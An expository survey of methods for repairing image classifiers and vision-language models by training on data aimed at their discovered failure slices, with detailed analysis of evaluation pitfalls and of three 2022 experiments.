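# Repairing Vision Models with Data Targeted at Their Discovered Failures

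## What repairing a discovered failure means and how it is tested

Repairing a vision model with targeted data means finding a recognizable kind of image that the model gets wrong, gathering more images of that kind, and training the model on them. One such failure occurs in ViT-H/14, a large classifier that assigns photographs to the categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports, from a study with human testers, that ViT-H/14 frequently labels a banana on a kitchen countertop "microwave" when there is no microwave in the picture. The classifier has apparently learned a shortcut, a cue that gives the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Countertops and microwaves tend to appear together, so the countertop alone can produce the label.

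A tester who notices one such mistake can type "banana on kitchen countertop" into an image search, run the classifier on the results and mark the wrong answers. If the mistake recurs, the tester labels the photographs "banana", sets some aside and trains the classifier further on the rest. If the retrained classifier gets most of the set-aside photographs right, it may now recognize bananas wherever they lie. Or it may have exchanged one shortcut for another, and answer "banana" for any countertop, including those with a microwave on them. The tester cannot tell which has happened from the set-aside photographs, because they all contain bananas.

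### Failure slices

A failure slice is a set of inputs that share a describable property and on which the model errs clearly more often than on average. The literature also calls it an error slice, a bug or a failure mode. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, define the accuracy of a model $f$ on a slice $S$ as

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}\{f(x) = y(x)\},$$

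where $y(x)$ is the correct label of image $x$ and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the model's answer matches it and 0 otherwise. A slice counts as failing when

$$\mathrm{Acc}(S) < \mathrm{Acc}(D) - \epsilon,$$

with $D$ the whole validation set and $\epsilon$ a margin that the tester picks. Xu and colleagues use a margin of one percentage point in their main experiments. They also require the slice to be rare, at most 5% of the data, because they want to repair failures that come from too few training examples. That second condition is a guess about the cause and not part of what makes a slice fail. The countertop bananas could fail because of what countertops usually accompany, however many bananas the training set holds.

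Gao and colleagues say a model has a bug when its expected failure rate on all images that fit a description, whether or not anyone has collected them, is far above its ordinary failure rate. A repair is meant to lower that expected rate, but a finite slice can only estimate it. On 200 images at 90% accuracy, the standard error is about two points, twice the one-point margin.

The problem grows with the number of slices searched. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) tags every image with attributes such as object color, background and lighting, then enumerates combinations of tags and discards those with fewer than ten images. A model that is right 90% of the time will, by chance, get seven or fewer of ten images right about 7% of the time. Among a thousand ten-image slices with no real problem, about seventy would look like failures. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also warn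 in *CB-SLICE* that some discovered slices are noise, and they rank slices higher when the wrong answers agree and the images lie close together in the model's own representation. A simpler safeguard is to draw new images that fit the slice's description and check whether the model still fails.

The discovery method is the procedure, human or automatic, that found the slice. Some methods cluster a model's errors and then caption each cluster, while HiBug2 tags first and slices afterwards. Vision-language models (VLMs) take images and text together, and here they usually answer questions in text. A second model can write these questions and adapt them to the VLM's answers.

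### Where targeted data come from

Targeted data are training images that someone retrieves, generates or edits to resemble a failure slice.

Retrieval draws on a large pool of existing images. Gao and colleagues search LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images, using CLIP, a model that maps images and text into one vector space so that a photograph and a fitting description land near each other. The tester turns the phrase "banana on kitchen countertop" into a vector and fetches the images with the nearest vectors. The query can also be an image, or a blend of image and phrase, which steers the search toward pictures that resemble earlier failures. The results are real photographs, but someone must still check what they show. CLIP also handles long descriptions poorly, especially those with several relations between objects, and a web collection may hold few images from a specialized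 field such as medical imaging.

Text-to-image models can generate images from a prompt, which removes the need to search for existing ones. They can produce any number of images of scenes that people rarely photograph. Xu and colleagues object that the images may look unlike the original training data and that the generator may not follow the whole prompt. For example, given a prompt for a darker-skinned woman with red hair and a sad expression, it often produces a darker-skinned man with black hair.

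Their own method edits existing images instead. An image generator redraws a training photograph, keeping its outlines but changing one or more attributes, such as hair color. The edited picture keeps the old label, which is still correct only if the edit leaves the labeled property unchanged. A VLM then checks that the intended change happened and that the label still fits. For the banana, an editor would leave the fruit alone and put a countertop under it.

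Training a VLM requires a question and an answer along with each picture, so the training data can contain shortcuts in the text as well as in the pictures. If questions of one form nearly always have the answer "no", a model can learn to answer "no" to that form and ignore the image.

### Ways to train on them

The most thorough option is to retrain from scratch on the old and new data together, as Xu and colleagues do. This requires the original training set and enough compute to train on it again. Fine-tuning takes less compute because it continues training from the existing weights, usually on a small set and for a short time. However, it does not constrain the model to keep its old answers on other images.

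Restricting what training may change can limit the damage. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares three repair methods on a small ImageNet classifier with nine classes, which classified only 18.6% of 752 unusually difficult photographs correctly. Fine-tuning all the weights until the classifier got every repair image right lowered its accuracy on ordinary validation images by 8 to 15 percentage points, depending on settings and on how many of the photographs were used for the repair. Fine-tuning a single layer and stopping early did not lower validation accuracy, but left accuracy on the repair images at 28% or less. The third method computed the smallest change to one layer that made the classifier get every repair image right, and in the best layer this lowered validation accuracy by 1 to 5 points. Repair accuracy was measured on the same images used for the repair. Because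 the photographs had no common feature, there were no new images of the same kind to test whether the repair carried over.

Retraining only the last layer is a common special case. The last layer turns the network's existing features into a label, so changing it can reduce the weight on "countertop" but cannot make the network detect something those features don't represent. *GH-ESD* (2025) uses this kind of repair, under the name DFR, to compare discovery methods on two image sets where classifiers are known to rely on misleading cues.

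For VLMs the usual choice is LoRA, which keeps each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$. Their product is added to $W$, giving $W + BA$ up to a scaling factor. The trainable part is often around 1% of the model. Even though $W$ is fixed, training can change the model's behavior outside the slice, because the added product acts on every input.

Any of these methods can include replay, which mixes general training examples into the repair data so that the model keeps its other abilities. In *VisionPsy-Nano*, Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM small enough for a phone on a corpus aimed at a few skills, such as reading documents and following instructions. With that corpus alone, the model's average on visual perception benchmarks fell from 60.9 to 54.1. When they mixed the earlier training data back in and set separate learning rates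 for the parts of the model, the average reached 61.7. Because they made both changes at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of replay, but the initial drop shows that a small model can lose skills that its new data neglect.

### Three questions for a repair

The usual measure of whether a repair holds on new images of the same kind is the repair rate, the share of held-out failures that the model gets right after the repair. To measure it, the experimenter runs the discovery method and withholds some of the failures from training. Held-out failures from the same search are a fairly easy test, because photographs from one web collection can be near-duplicates and generated pictures share the look of their generator. A harder test uses images from another source or, for a VLM, rewords the question. If the gain shrinks sharply, part of what the model learned was specific to the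 source or the phrasing.

A model can also improve on new images because of the extra training itself, rather than because the data targeted the failure. A generic-data control tests for this by training a comparison model on the same number of new images that are not aimed at the failure. Hashmi and colleagues ran this control, using the same starting model for both kinds of data. Training on diagnosed weaknesses raised the average on document-reading benchmarks from 70.9 to 72.5, while training on an equally large random sample lowered it to 70.3. Targeting mattered mainly in this area, since the targeted model stayed within 0.2 points of its starting scores in the other three skill areas.

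The tester also checks whether the repair has lowered the model's accuracy on other images. A control slice is a slice that the repair did not target and that the tester examines for this damage. To choose one, the tester has to consider what the model could now confuse with the repaired kind. For bananas on countertops, the natural choice is kitchens with a real microwave. If the model has merely learned to predict "banana" whenever it sees a countertop, its accuracy will drop there first.

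One can also compare the old and new models item by item, not only on chosen slices. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) lists four possible outcomes for each item: both models are right, both are wrong, the new one corrects an error, or the new one makes an error that the old one did not, which is a regression. The change in accuracy is the share of corrections minus the share of regressions, so it can be small even when the new model corrects many errors and introduces about as many.

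Regression counts also need a baseline, because retraining causes regressions even without a repair. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of one classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, yet they disagreed on 10.4% of the images. If the disagreements split evenly, swapping one copy for the other makes 5.2% of all images regress. A model retrained from scratch on targeted data will therefore show thousands of regressions on a large test set whatever the data contain, so the fair comparison is with a model retrained without the targeted data. Training can also reduce regressions directly. In a similar experiment, Yan and colleagues penalized the new model for departing from the old one's outputs, most heavily where the old one was right, and regressions fell from 6.4% to 2.4% of images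 at nearly the same error rate.

A repair may remove failures or only move them to cases the original search did not cover. The original list of failures describes the model before the repair, so the tester needs to search the repaired model again. Repeating the original search is the minimum, but it has the same blind spots as before. For example, a method that sorts faces by hair color and expression will not report a new failure that depends on head pose. It is better to add a search that seeks variety. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains a question-writing model against a target VLM, rewarding questions that are both hard and different from one another so that the search does not settle on weaknesses it has already found.

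Hashmi and colleagues found a failure of this type. Over four stages of training, their model's average on 17 benchmarks rose from 54.9 to 62.3. Over the same stages, on a separate set of 395 prompts that call for long answers, the number of answers that fell into endless repetition rose from 4 to 17. Benchmarks with answers of a few words could not have revealed this. A further stage of training against repetition reduced the count to 1. The counts are small, and in a second run of the same recipe the count rose only from 4 to 6, which could be chance. The same automatic rules also selected the repetitions for training and counted them in the test, so any repetition the rules miss would have been left out of both.

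### Why the repair rate alone misleads

The repair rate is the most natural number to report and can be the least informative. Take any set of test items, and let $a$ be the original model's accuracy on it, $r$ the share of its errors that the new model corrects, and $g$ the share of its right answers that the new model gets wrong. The new accuracy is

$$a' = a(1-g) + (1-a)\,r.$$

Held-out failures are items that the original model got wrong, so $a = 0$ by construction and the formula reduces to $a' = r$. The term with $g$ drops out, so accuracy on these items cannot show whether training broke answers that the model previously got right.

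A repair can make previously right answers wrong inside the slice as well as outside it, and the repair rate doesn't count them. Suppose the classifier got 60% of countertop bananas right before the repair, and the repair rate is 75%. If all the previously right answers stay right, accuracy on the slice rises to 90%. If half of them become wrong, accuracy stays at 60%, but the repair rate is still 75%.

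Chance also inflates the repair rate. A model that answers yes/no questions at random gets about half of them wrong. A second model that answers at random will get about half of those failures right, which gives a repair rate of about 50% even though nothing was repaired. Real models do not guess on everything, but a search for failures will pick up many items on which the model gave the right and wrong answers nearly equal probability, and almost any further training will correct some of them.

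Testing a repair only on the original model's failures can mislead, so it should also be tested on unconditioned items, which are drawn whether or not the original model failed on them. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) repaired 88.9% of one VLM's held-out failures on negated questions, but the model's accuracy on unconditioned negated questions fell from 88.7% to 79.7%.

An unconditioned test is useful only if it is large or well targeted. Suppose a repair raises accuracy from 60% to 90% on a slice that makes up 2% of all inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs, 200 belong to the slice, and the model now gets 180 of them right instead of 120. Those 60 additional correct answers raise overall accuracy by 0.6 points. Sixty new errors among the other 9,800 inputs would cancel that gain while lowering accuracy on those inputs by about 0.61 points.

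An ordinary test set would show no change in this case, because the gain and the loss offset each other. Removing the slice's items exposes the loss in principle, but a loss this small is hard to detect. Qi and Wang check for side effects on benchmarks of 300 to about 2,300 questions. A drop of 0.61 points is fewer than two answers on 300 questions and fourteen on 2,300. Suppose the new model corrects 2.0% of the items outside the slice and introduces errors on 2.6%. The standard error of the difference on 2,300 questions is then about 0.45 points, so the loss cannot be confidently distinguished from zero. Detecting it four times out of five would take nearly 10,000 questions.

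That calculation assumes the damage is spread thinly over all other inputs. If the same sixty errors all fall in one other slice of 200 inputs, accuracy there drops from 90% to 60%, and a hundred images of that kind are enough to detect the drop, provided the tester has thought to collect them.

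## Two experiments of 2022: generated images and look-alike web images

In 2022 two research groups automated the whole cycle of finding failures, gathering similar images and retraining. A group at MIT used software to describe each failure in words, then generated new images from the description. A group at the University of Maryland searched a large web collection for photographs that looked like the failures, without using descriptions.

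### From a failure direction to a prompt

If a classifier keeps making the same kind of mistake, the images it gets wrong should have something in common, and a much simpler classifier should be able to predict the mistakes. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, build their method on this idea. They run the trained model on a validation set and turn every image into a CLIP vector. For each class they then fit a linear support vector machine (SVM), which finds a flat boundary between the images the model got right and those it got wrong. The SVM gives an image with vector $x$ the score

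$$h(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

which is positive where it expects a right answer and negative where it expects an error. The vector $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary, and this is the failure direction. The further an image lies on the negative side, the harder it should be for the model.

The model's own internal features worked poorly for finding its failures. A network that fits its training data perfectly may have memorized the few unusual examples, so similar test images can end up far from them in its feature space. An SVM trained on those features mostly reproduced the model's own confidence. Features from another image network worked almost as well as CLIP's, but CLIP also places captions in the same space as images.

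That allows the SVM to score captions. Jain and colleagues take a reference caption for the class, such as "a photo of a cat", and a list of more specific ones. If $r$ is the vector of the reference caption and $c$ that of a specific one, they compute

$$d_c = \frac{c-r}{\lVert c-r\rVert},$$

which keeps only what the longer caption adds. The caption with the lowest $h(d_c)$ becomes the description of the failure. For one model's cats it was a white cat on grass.

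The method can only choose from captions on its list. For cats, the list combines eight colors with ten settings, each optional, which makes 99 captions. If the model actually failed on blurry cats, the method could only return a color, a setting or both. It also finds only the most prominent failure in each class.

Jain and colleagues checked the discovery step against labels that did not come from CLIP. They trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on data with four times as many old men as old women, and four times as many young women as young men. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test data but 89% of the images that the SVMs flagged as likely errors. Among chest X-rays without effusion (fluid around the lungs), 38% were taken in a position suited to patients too ill to stand, compared with 60% of those the SVM flagged. The failure directions therefore pick up real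 patterns in a model's errors.

### The CIFAR-10 repair

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A standard network, ResNet18, classifies 93% of the test images correctly, which leaves few errors to study. Jain and colleagues therefore trained a weaker copy on a fifth of the training images and fitted the SVMs on another fifth. The weaker copy reached 79.1% accuracy. They gave the hardest caption for each class to Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, and generated 100 images per class. Then they added these images to the training set and retrained the last layer.

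Two comparison models received the same number of generated images, one set made from the reference captions and the other from the easiest captions. The reference images are a good generic-data control because they come from the same generator, so any benefit from its general style would appear in both models.

For each class, Jain and colleagues tested on the real photographs whose CLIP vectors lay closest to the hard caption. On these photographs, images generated from the hard captions raised accuracy more than the reference images did. They plot the advantage as curves but give no numbers in the text. The test is unconditioned, so it also counts any photographs in the group that the model got right before the repair and wrong after it. Images generated from the easy captions had no such advantage on easy test images, perhaps because the model already did well there and had less room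 to improve.

Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 79.1% to 77.8% with the hard captions. It fell to 78.4% with the reference captions and 78.5% with the easy ones, so about half of the loss occurred regardless of which captions were used to generate the images. The remaining 0.6 points amount to sixty of the 10,000 test images. Jain and colleagues did not fit new SVMs to the repaired model's errors, which would have been an easy way to check whether the additional errors had a pattern.

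Later methods changed what to generate. Xu and colleagues edit existing photographs instead of generating whole scenes. *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* generates variants of only the training images that a classifier does not learn early, without using descriptions of failures. This worked better than generating variants of the whole training set.

### Selecting real images

The same SVMs can also choose real photographs from a pool. CIFAR-100 groups its 100 classes into twenty larger ones, such as "aquatic mammals". Jain and colleagues removed 75% of the training images of one member of each larger class, for example the beavers, and then trained a network to name the larger class. The hardest caption named the depleted member for sixteen of the twenty larger classes.

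They then added the 100 pool images with the lowest SVM scores for each larger class and retrained. Over five runs, this raised accuracy on the depleted members more than adding random images or the images on which the model was least confident. Overall accuracy rose from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.2% for random images and 71.6% for low-confidence images.

The dataset's own labels determine which test images show beavers, so this result does not depend on CLIP to identify them. But the experimenters caused the failure by removing beavers, so adding them back was almost certain to help. Failures in ordinary models can have other causes.

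In the face experiment, Jain and colleagues repaired the model without new images by doubling the training weight of the images that the SVMs flagged. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 59.0% on young men and from 54.2% to 56.8% on old women. It fell by 1.2 points on young women and barely changed on old men. Human annotations defined these groups too. The gains were small, but even doubling the weight of every image annotated as belonging to the rare groups raised accuracy on them by only about three points.

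### Testing a repair in the representation that found the failure

The CIFAR-10 repair lacks an outside check of this kind. The SVM finds the failure and picks the caption in CLIP space. Stable Diffusion encodes the caption with a CLIP text encoder, and closeness in CLIP space then determines which test photographs count as white cats on grass. Jain and colleagues support this last step with rows of example images that match their captions. They do not count how many of the selected images match, or how many white cats on grass the selection missed.

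Let $S$ be the true slice and $C$ the set of test images that CLIP selects for it. Let $p$ be the share of $C$ that belongs to $S$, and $q$ the share of $S$ that CLIP finds. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, split error rates along these lines, and the same split works for the gain $\Delta$ in accuracy from a repair:

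$$\Delta_C = p\,\Delta_{C\cap S} + (1-p)\,\Delta_{C\setminus S}, \qquad \Delta_S = q\,\Delta_{C\cap S} + (1-q)\,\Delta_{S\setminus C}.$$

The experiment measures accuracy on the photographs CLIP selects, but the repair is supposed to raise accuracy on all photographs that match the caption. Suppose that every photograph CLIP selects does show a white cat on grass, but that it finds only 40% of such photographs. If accuracy rises by ten points on those and not at all on the rest, the measured gain is ten points and the true gain is four. Such a gap is plausible because the selected photographs are the ones CLIP places closest to the caption that produced the training images, so they probably resemble those images most.

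Gannamaneni and colleagues show how far CLIP's slices can differ from slices based on human annotation. They tested a classifier that should label celebrity portraits "person" but often labeled people in hats "artifact". The slice of women in hats had 7,393 images and an error rate of 38% when based on CLIP's labels, but 2,947 images and an error rate of 69% when based on human annotation. CLIP had wrongly included easier pictures, which made the failure look much milder. The tested model's error rate can also differ between images that CLIP labels correctly and those it labels wrongly, so CLIP's mistakes cannot be treated as random noise.

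They also ran the failure-direction method on this classifier. The worst slice it found contained 2,642 images and had an error rate of 43%, compared with less than 6% overall. The slice's description correctly mentioned hats. But its overlap with the worst annotated slice, women in hats, was only 0.11, where 1 would mean identical sets. This implies that only about a fifth of the flagged images showed women in hats. The method found a real weakness but did not isolate the group where it was most severe.

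The CIFAR-10 gain is real for the photographs in the comparison, since the hard-caption and reference models were tested on the same ones. Whether it extends to white cats on grass that CLIP does not group with them is unknown. People could help check this by labeling a sample of the test images without seeing the CLIP scores. Similarly, Gannamaneni and colleagues check 60 images per attribute by hand and use the result to correct the measured error rates.

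Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024), in *PRIME*, argue that such methods often produce poor descriptions and groups of images that do not belong together. Chen and colleagues trace the poor grouping to CLIP, because its vectors mix many attributes and images with similar vectors may not share the attribute that matters. Even so, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) uses CLIP to represent images in its main experiments and describes the practice as generally adopted.

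### Look-alikes from the web

In *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) take a sample of images that a model gets wrong and use each one, rather than a description, to search for similar photographs in a large pool with unreliable labels. The failures need not have a describable property in common, so they do not form a failure slice in the strict sense.

The model was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Singla and colleagues chose 160 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, all of them difficult for twenty strong models. They took the failures from ImageNet-V2, a later replication of the ImageNet test set in several overlapping versions. They used the model's 1,031 errors on the hardest version as seeds for the search and held out another 719 errors on images outside that version.

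For the pool, they searched the photo site Flickr for the names of the 160 classes and took up to 30,000 results for each name. The search terms are only rough labels, since a search for a snake can return a picture with no snake in it. They also removed pool images that looked too much like a test image. For each class, they kept a pool image only if its distance from every test image was greater than the smallest distance between an ImageNet training image and a test image. The filter removed only 929 photographs and left 952,022.

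Whether two images count as similar depends on the features a network gives them, so Singla and colleagues compared four networks on photographs labeled by object and setting. The best was a version of DINO, a vision transformer that learns without labels. Its nearest neighbors matched the original photograph's object and setting more often than the other networks' did. All four networks preserved the setting less reliably than the object, which matters because a failure may involve an ordinary object in an unusual place.

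For each seed they took 46 similar photographs, or 47,426 in all, using each photograph for only one seed. They searched only among pool images with the seed's rough label. Without that restriction, searching with a picture of a king snake returned similar-looking scenes with no king snake, which would have been labeled as king snakes in training. They then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet plus the selected photographs.

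### What the gain of 9.45 points measures

The new model got 29.62% of the held-out failures right, compared with 20.17% for a model given the same number of random pool images per class. Singla and colleagues report this 9.45-point difference as their gain over baselines that keep test accuracy. The random images are an unusually close generic-data control, since both sets come from the same site and have the same mix of classes.

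The choice of baseline matters. In the 2024 conference version, Singla and colleagues added further comparisons, including one with a model also trained on a billion photographs with social-media hashtags. That model got 24.20% of the held-out failures right and did slightly better than the original model on ImageNet. Singla and colleagues' method beat it by 5.4 points on the held-out failures, although the hashtag-trained model needed vastly more data.

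Retraining alone probably accounts for much of the 29.62%. In Yan and colleagues' experiment with two copies of one classifier, each copy corrects about 24% of the other's errors, with the disagreements split evenly. The random-image model's 20% may therefore reflect little more than retraining.

Singla and colleagues also tested all 1,668 images of the 160 classes from which they had drawn the held-out failures. The original model got 949 of these right. Their accuracies imply the following numbers of corrections and regressions:

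| Added to the ImageNet training set | Images added | Failures corrected, of 719 | Right answers lost, of 949 | Accuracy on all 1,668 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (original model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 56.89% |
| The seeds only | 1,031 | 112 | 119 | 56.47% |
| Random pool images | 47,426 | 145 | 113 | 58.81% |
| Look-alikes chosen with DINO | 47,426 | 213 | 97 | 63.85% |
| The whole pool | 952,022 | 166 | 217 | 53.84% |

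The look-alikes corrected 68 more failures than the random images and lost 16 fewer right answers. Even the seeds alone lost around a hundred right answers, so the look-alikes do not seem to have caused extra damage in these classes.

The seeds-only model's results show why the search was necessary. After training on the seeds, it got 44% of them right but only 16% of the held-out failures. The look-alike model, which never trained on the seeds, got 36% of them right and 30% of the held-out failures, so part of its improvement was specific to the seeds that had guided the search.

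DINO's advantage over other features was smaller on held-out failures than the neighbor comparison suggests. Searching with features from the failing ResNet-50 itself corrected 28.09% of these failures, eleven fewer images than the best DINO version. A second DINO version corrected 26.98%. Most of the benefit came from searching for look-alikes rather than from the choice of network. The test also avoids the main weakness of the CIFAR-10 repair, because the ResNet-50's errors determine which images are held-out failures, whatever features the search uses.

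Adding the whole pool did much more harm. Accuracy on the 160 classes in the ordinary ImageNet test set fell from 62.89% to 49.22%, which Singla and colleagues attribute to the unreliable labels. Their weighting of the images probably made the drop worse. The pool holds almost 6,000 Flickr photographs per class, against about 1,300 in ImageNet, and they scaled the weights so that each class counted as much as before. The carefully labeled ImageNet photographs therefore supplied only about a fifth of the training signal for these classes. The random sample had equally unreliable labels but added only about 300 photographs per class, and accuracy on the same test images rose to 63.91%.

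The 2022 version also includes a harder test, using errors that all twenty strong models had made, which a new training run is less likely to correct by luck. On 264 such held-out failures, the look-alike model got 22 right, the whole-pool model 21 and the random-image model 8. Targeting still helped, but the repair rate was only 8%. With the second DINO version, it was 5%, or 13 images. Singla and colleagues inspected these images and found that several were neither mislabeled nor crowded with other objects, so at least some of the remaining errors are genuine failures.

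They conclude that the look-alike model kept its performance on all test sets. Its accuracy across all 1,000 ImageNet classes was almost unchanged, at 76.54% against 76.47%. But the 160 targeted classes gained 1.73 points, so the other 840 must have lost about a quarter of a point. The same calculation gives losses of 0.9 and 1.6 points for those 840 classes on the two parts of ImageNet-V2. The random images caused similar losses of 0.3, 1.4 and 1.1 points on the three test sets, while the seeds alone caused none. The losses therefore probably came from the large number of extra photographs for 160 classes, which may have made the model more likely to give those labels to pictures of something else.

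## Retrieving images for failures that people found: AdaVision

Searching a model's test-set errors can only reveal failures that the test set contains, and good models make few errors to study. Gao and colleagues instead had people use a tool called AdaVision to look for failures in LAION-5B. These testers found the bananas that ViT-H/14 labeled "microwave". Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the classifier on 600 images from such searches and compared it with a copy trained on 600 ordinary images of the same classes.

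### How the search works

AdaVision uses CLIP to retrieve images that match a tester's description, such as "stop sign", and runs the model on them. The tester then marks a few of the results as passed, failed or off-topic. A classifier's answer, such as "microwave", fails only if the object it names is nowhere in the picture.

To find more images like the earlier failures, AdaVision combines the description with up to three of the marked images in the next query. It selects these images at random, favoring confident errors and excluding right answers given with full confidence. It averages their CLIP vectors with random weights, then uses a random point between that average and the description's vector as the query. After each round, AdaVision retrains two small classifiers on the tester's marks and uses them to move likely failures to the top of the list and likely off-topic images to the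 bottom. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics, Gao and colleagues' term for groups of images defined by a description.

Forty people with training in machine learning tested classifiers, object detectors and captioning models with AdaVision, and each also did a round with plain text search. A topic counted as a bug if it had at least eight failures for detectors or ten for the other models. Of the 40 people, 28 found a bug with AdaVision and 16 did with text search alone.

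A steered search could also gather a few odd pictures and make a topic look worse than it is. To check for this, Gao and colleagues searched again with the description alone, left out images the testers had already seen, and labeled the first 50 results that fit. Over thirty topics, ViT-H/14 failed on 28.5% of these images, compared with 1.3% of the results for plain descriptions such as "a photo of a banana", so the topics that people found were real failure slices. In the same check, topics from Domino, an automatic method that clusters errors and captions the clusters, had failure rates of 7% to 9%, even after Gao and colleagues had discarded the nonsensical captions.

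### The repair and its generic-data control

The thirty topics cover six ImageNet classes: banana, broom, candle, lemon, sandal and wine bottle. For each class, one person spent twenty minutes searching for failures. That person was one of the researchers for candle and wine bottle. Gao and colleagues kept the five topics with the most failures in each class. These include lemon tea with a lemon, a broom in a closet, a candle by a window in a snowstorm, translucent sandals, and a wine bottle in a suitcase.

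They took twenty images from each topic, labeled them with the class name, and fine-tuned ViT-H/14 on the resulting 600. They describe this as training on failures, but each set of twenty probably includes some images that the model already got right, because they had told testers to leave a topic after about ten failures.

The generic-data control used 600 images found by searching LAION-5B for "an image of" each class. Both models learned the same six labels from the same collection, so the comparison isolates the effect of the testers' searches.

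The main test is unconditioned and uses 50 new images per topic. Gao and colleagues also collected 50 images per topic from Google Image Search and removed near-copies of images they had already used. The table gives percent accuracy averaged over three training runs. Its last two columns split the gain into the part that generic images also produced and the part that only the targeted images added.

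| Test | Before | After generic images | After targeted images | Gain from generic images | Added by targeting |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| The 30 targeted topics, LAION-5B images | 72.6 | 82.5 | 91.2 | +9.9 | +8.7 |
| The 30 targeted topics, Google images | 76.7 | 82.9 | 90.6 | +6.2 | +7.7 |
| 12 other failure topics in the six classes | 61.0 | 65.6 | 74.7 | +4.6 | +9.1 |
| 19 control topics | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.9 | −0.5 | +1.1 |
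| ImageNet, all classes | 88.4 | 88.5 | 88.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| ImageNet, the six classes | 87.7 | 93.1 | 92.9 | +5.4 | −0.2 |
| Five shifted test sets, the six classes | 78.0 | 82.1 | 84.0 | +4.1 | +1.9 |
| Five shifted test sets, all classes | 77.7 | 78.0 | 78.2 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

The testers' searches account for only part of the 18.6 points gained on new LAION-5B images. In the control, training on generic images gained 9.9 points, so targeting added the other 8.7. Targeting still halved the remaining errors, from 17.5% of these images with the generic model to 8.8% with the targeted model.

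The result on Google images is encouraging because what the model learned from the unusual scenes themselves mostly carried over. The total gain is smaller there, at 13.9 points instead of 18.6, so some of what the model learned was specific to LAION-5B. But most of the drop is in the generic part of the gain, which shrinks from 9.9 to 6.2 points, while the part due to targeting falls only from 8.7 to 7.7.

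### Why ordinary images helped so much

Surprisingly, the generic images helped, even though the original model was right on nearly 99% of such pictures and so had few mistakes to learn from. A likely explanation is that training on only six labels makes a model more likely to give those labels. Every picture in the targeted topics contains one of the six objects, so this bias can only help there. For example, a photograph of a lemon beside a cup of tea has several plausible labels, and a slight bias toward "lemon" may be enough to change the model's answer.

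The scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs fit this explanation. Accuracy on the six classes rose by more than five points with either set of images, and the targeted set had no advantage. The targeted set did have an advantage on the difficult topics, so there the model must have learned something more specific than a preference for the six class names.

The generic-data control cannot show whether choosing failures mattered or only choosing unusual scenes, because the targeted images differed from the generic ones in both respects. A third set, of lemon tea photographs picked regardless of how the model did on them, would separate the two effects. Qi and Wang later ran this kind of control on a VLM. Selecting failures added 8.5 points on held-out failures but only 0.8 on unconditioned pairs of questions.

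Gao and colleagues trained very lightly, with a listed learning rate of 0.00001 and five steps of 16 images each. If they literally meant five steps, each run would have taken very little computation but used at most 80 of the 600 images, fewer than three per topic on average. They may instead have meant five passes through the data, in which case each run made about 190 updates.

### Drawings, odd poses and failures nobody targeted

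The five shifted test sets contain ImageNet's classes under other conditions. ImageNet-V2 is the replication that Singla and colleagues took their failures from. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an earlier classifier got wrong, ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings, and ImageNet-R contains other renditions, such as paintings and toys. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual positions and places. On the six treated classes, targeted images raised the average by 6.0 points and generic images raised it by 4.1, so generic training accounts for about two thirds of the gain here.

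Targeting helped most on ImageNet-A, where the targeted model scored 76.8% and the generic one 71.2%. On ImageNet-R the scores were 93.9% and 90.5%, but this test is less independent of the training data, because the training topics included lemon clip art, toy bananas and a sandal ornament, the kind of picture that ImageNet-R collects. The generic model did better on ImageNet-V2, with 71.7% against 69.4%, but that set has only ten photographs per class, so the difference over six classes is about one photograph.

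As a stricter test of whether the repair spread, Gao and colleagues measured accuracy on failures that were not used in training. They found two more failure topics in each class, including curling brooms on ice, hexagonal candles, lace sandals and wine bottles in a wine fridge. Accuracy on these twelve topics rose from 61.0% to 74.7% with targeted images and to 65.6% with generic ones. The 9.1-point advantage over generic images was about as large as on the topics that the targeted images were chosen to fix.

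Some of the twelve topics closely resemble the training topics. A lemon on a waffle, for example, is similar to a lemon on a pancake with condensed milk. But curling brooms have little in common with brooms in closets, and the result suggests that the model became better in general at recognizing these objects in unfamiliar surroundings. It still misclassified a quarter of the images afterwards, so collecting images for thirty topics did not fix every failure in the six classes.

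All these pictures, like the targeted ones, contain an object from the six classes. Accuracy on them could rise because the model recognizes the objects better or because it predicts "lemon" or "broom" more often. Distinguishing between these explanations requires pictures for which those labels are wrong.

### Control topics

ImageNet's overall accuracy is too coarse to rule out harm to a few classes. It was 88.4% both before and after the repair, but because that figure is rounded to a tenth of a point, the number of correctly classified test images could have changed by up to 50 out of 50,000. The six treated classes gained about 16 of their 300 images, so the other 994 classes could have lost up to about 65. That loss would hardly matter if it were spread over all of them, but if it fell entirely on a dozen classes that the model might now confuse with the treated ones, such as mops and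 microwaves, accuracy on those classes would drop by eleven points.

Gao and colleagues also chose their training settings in early trials because these settings lowered ImageNet accuracy only slightly. The stable score shows that they could repair the model without losing much ImageNet accuracy, but it is weak evidence that such repairs are safe in general, because they chose the settings to get that result.

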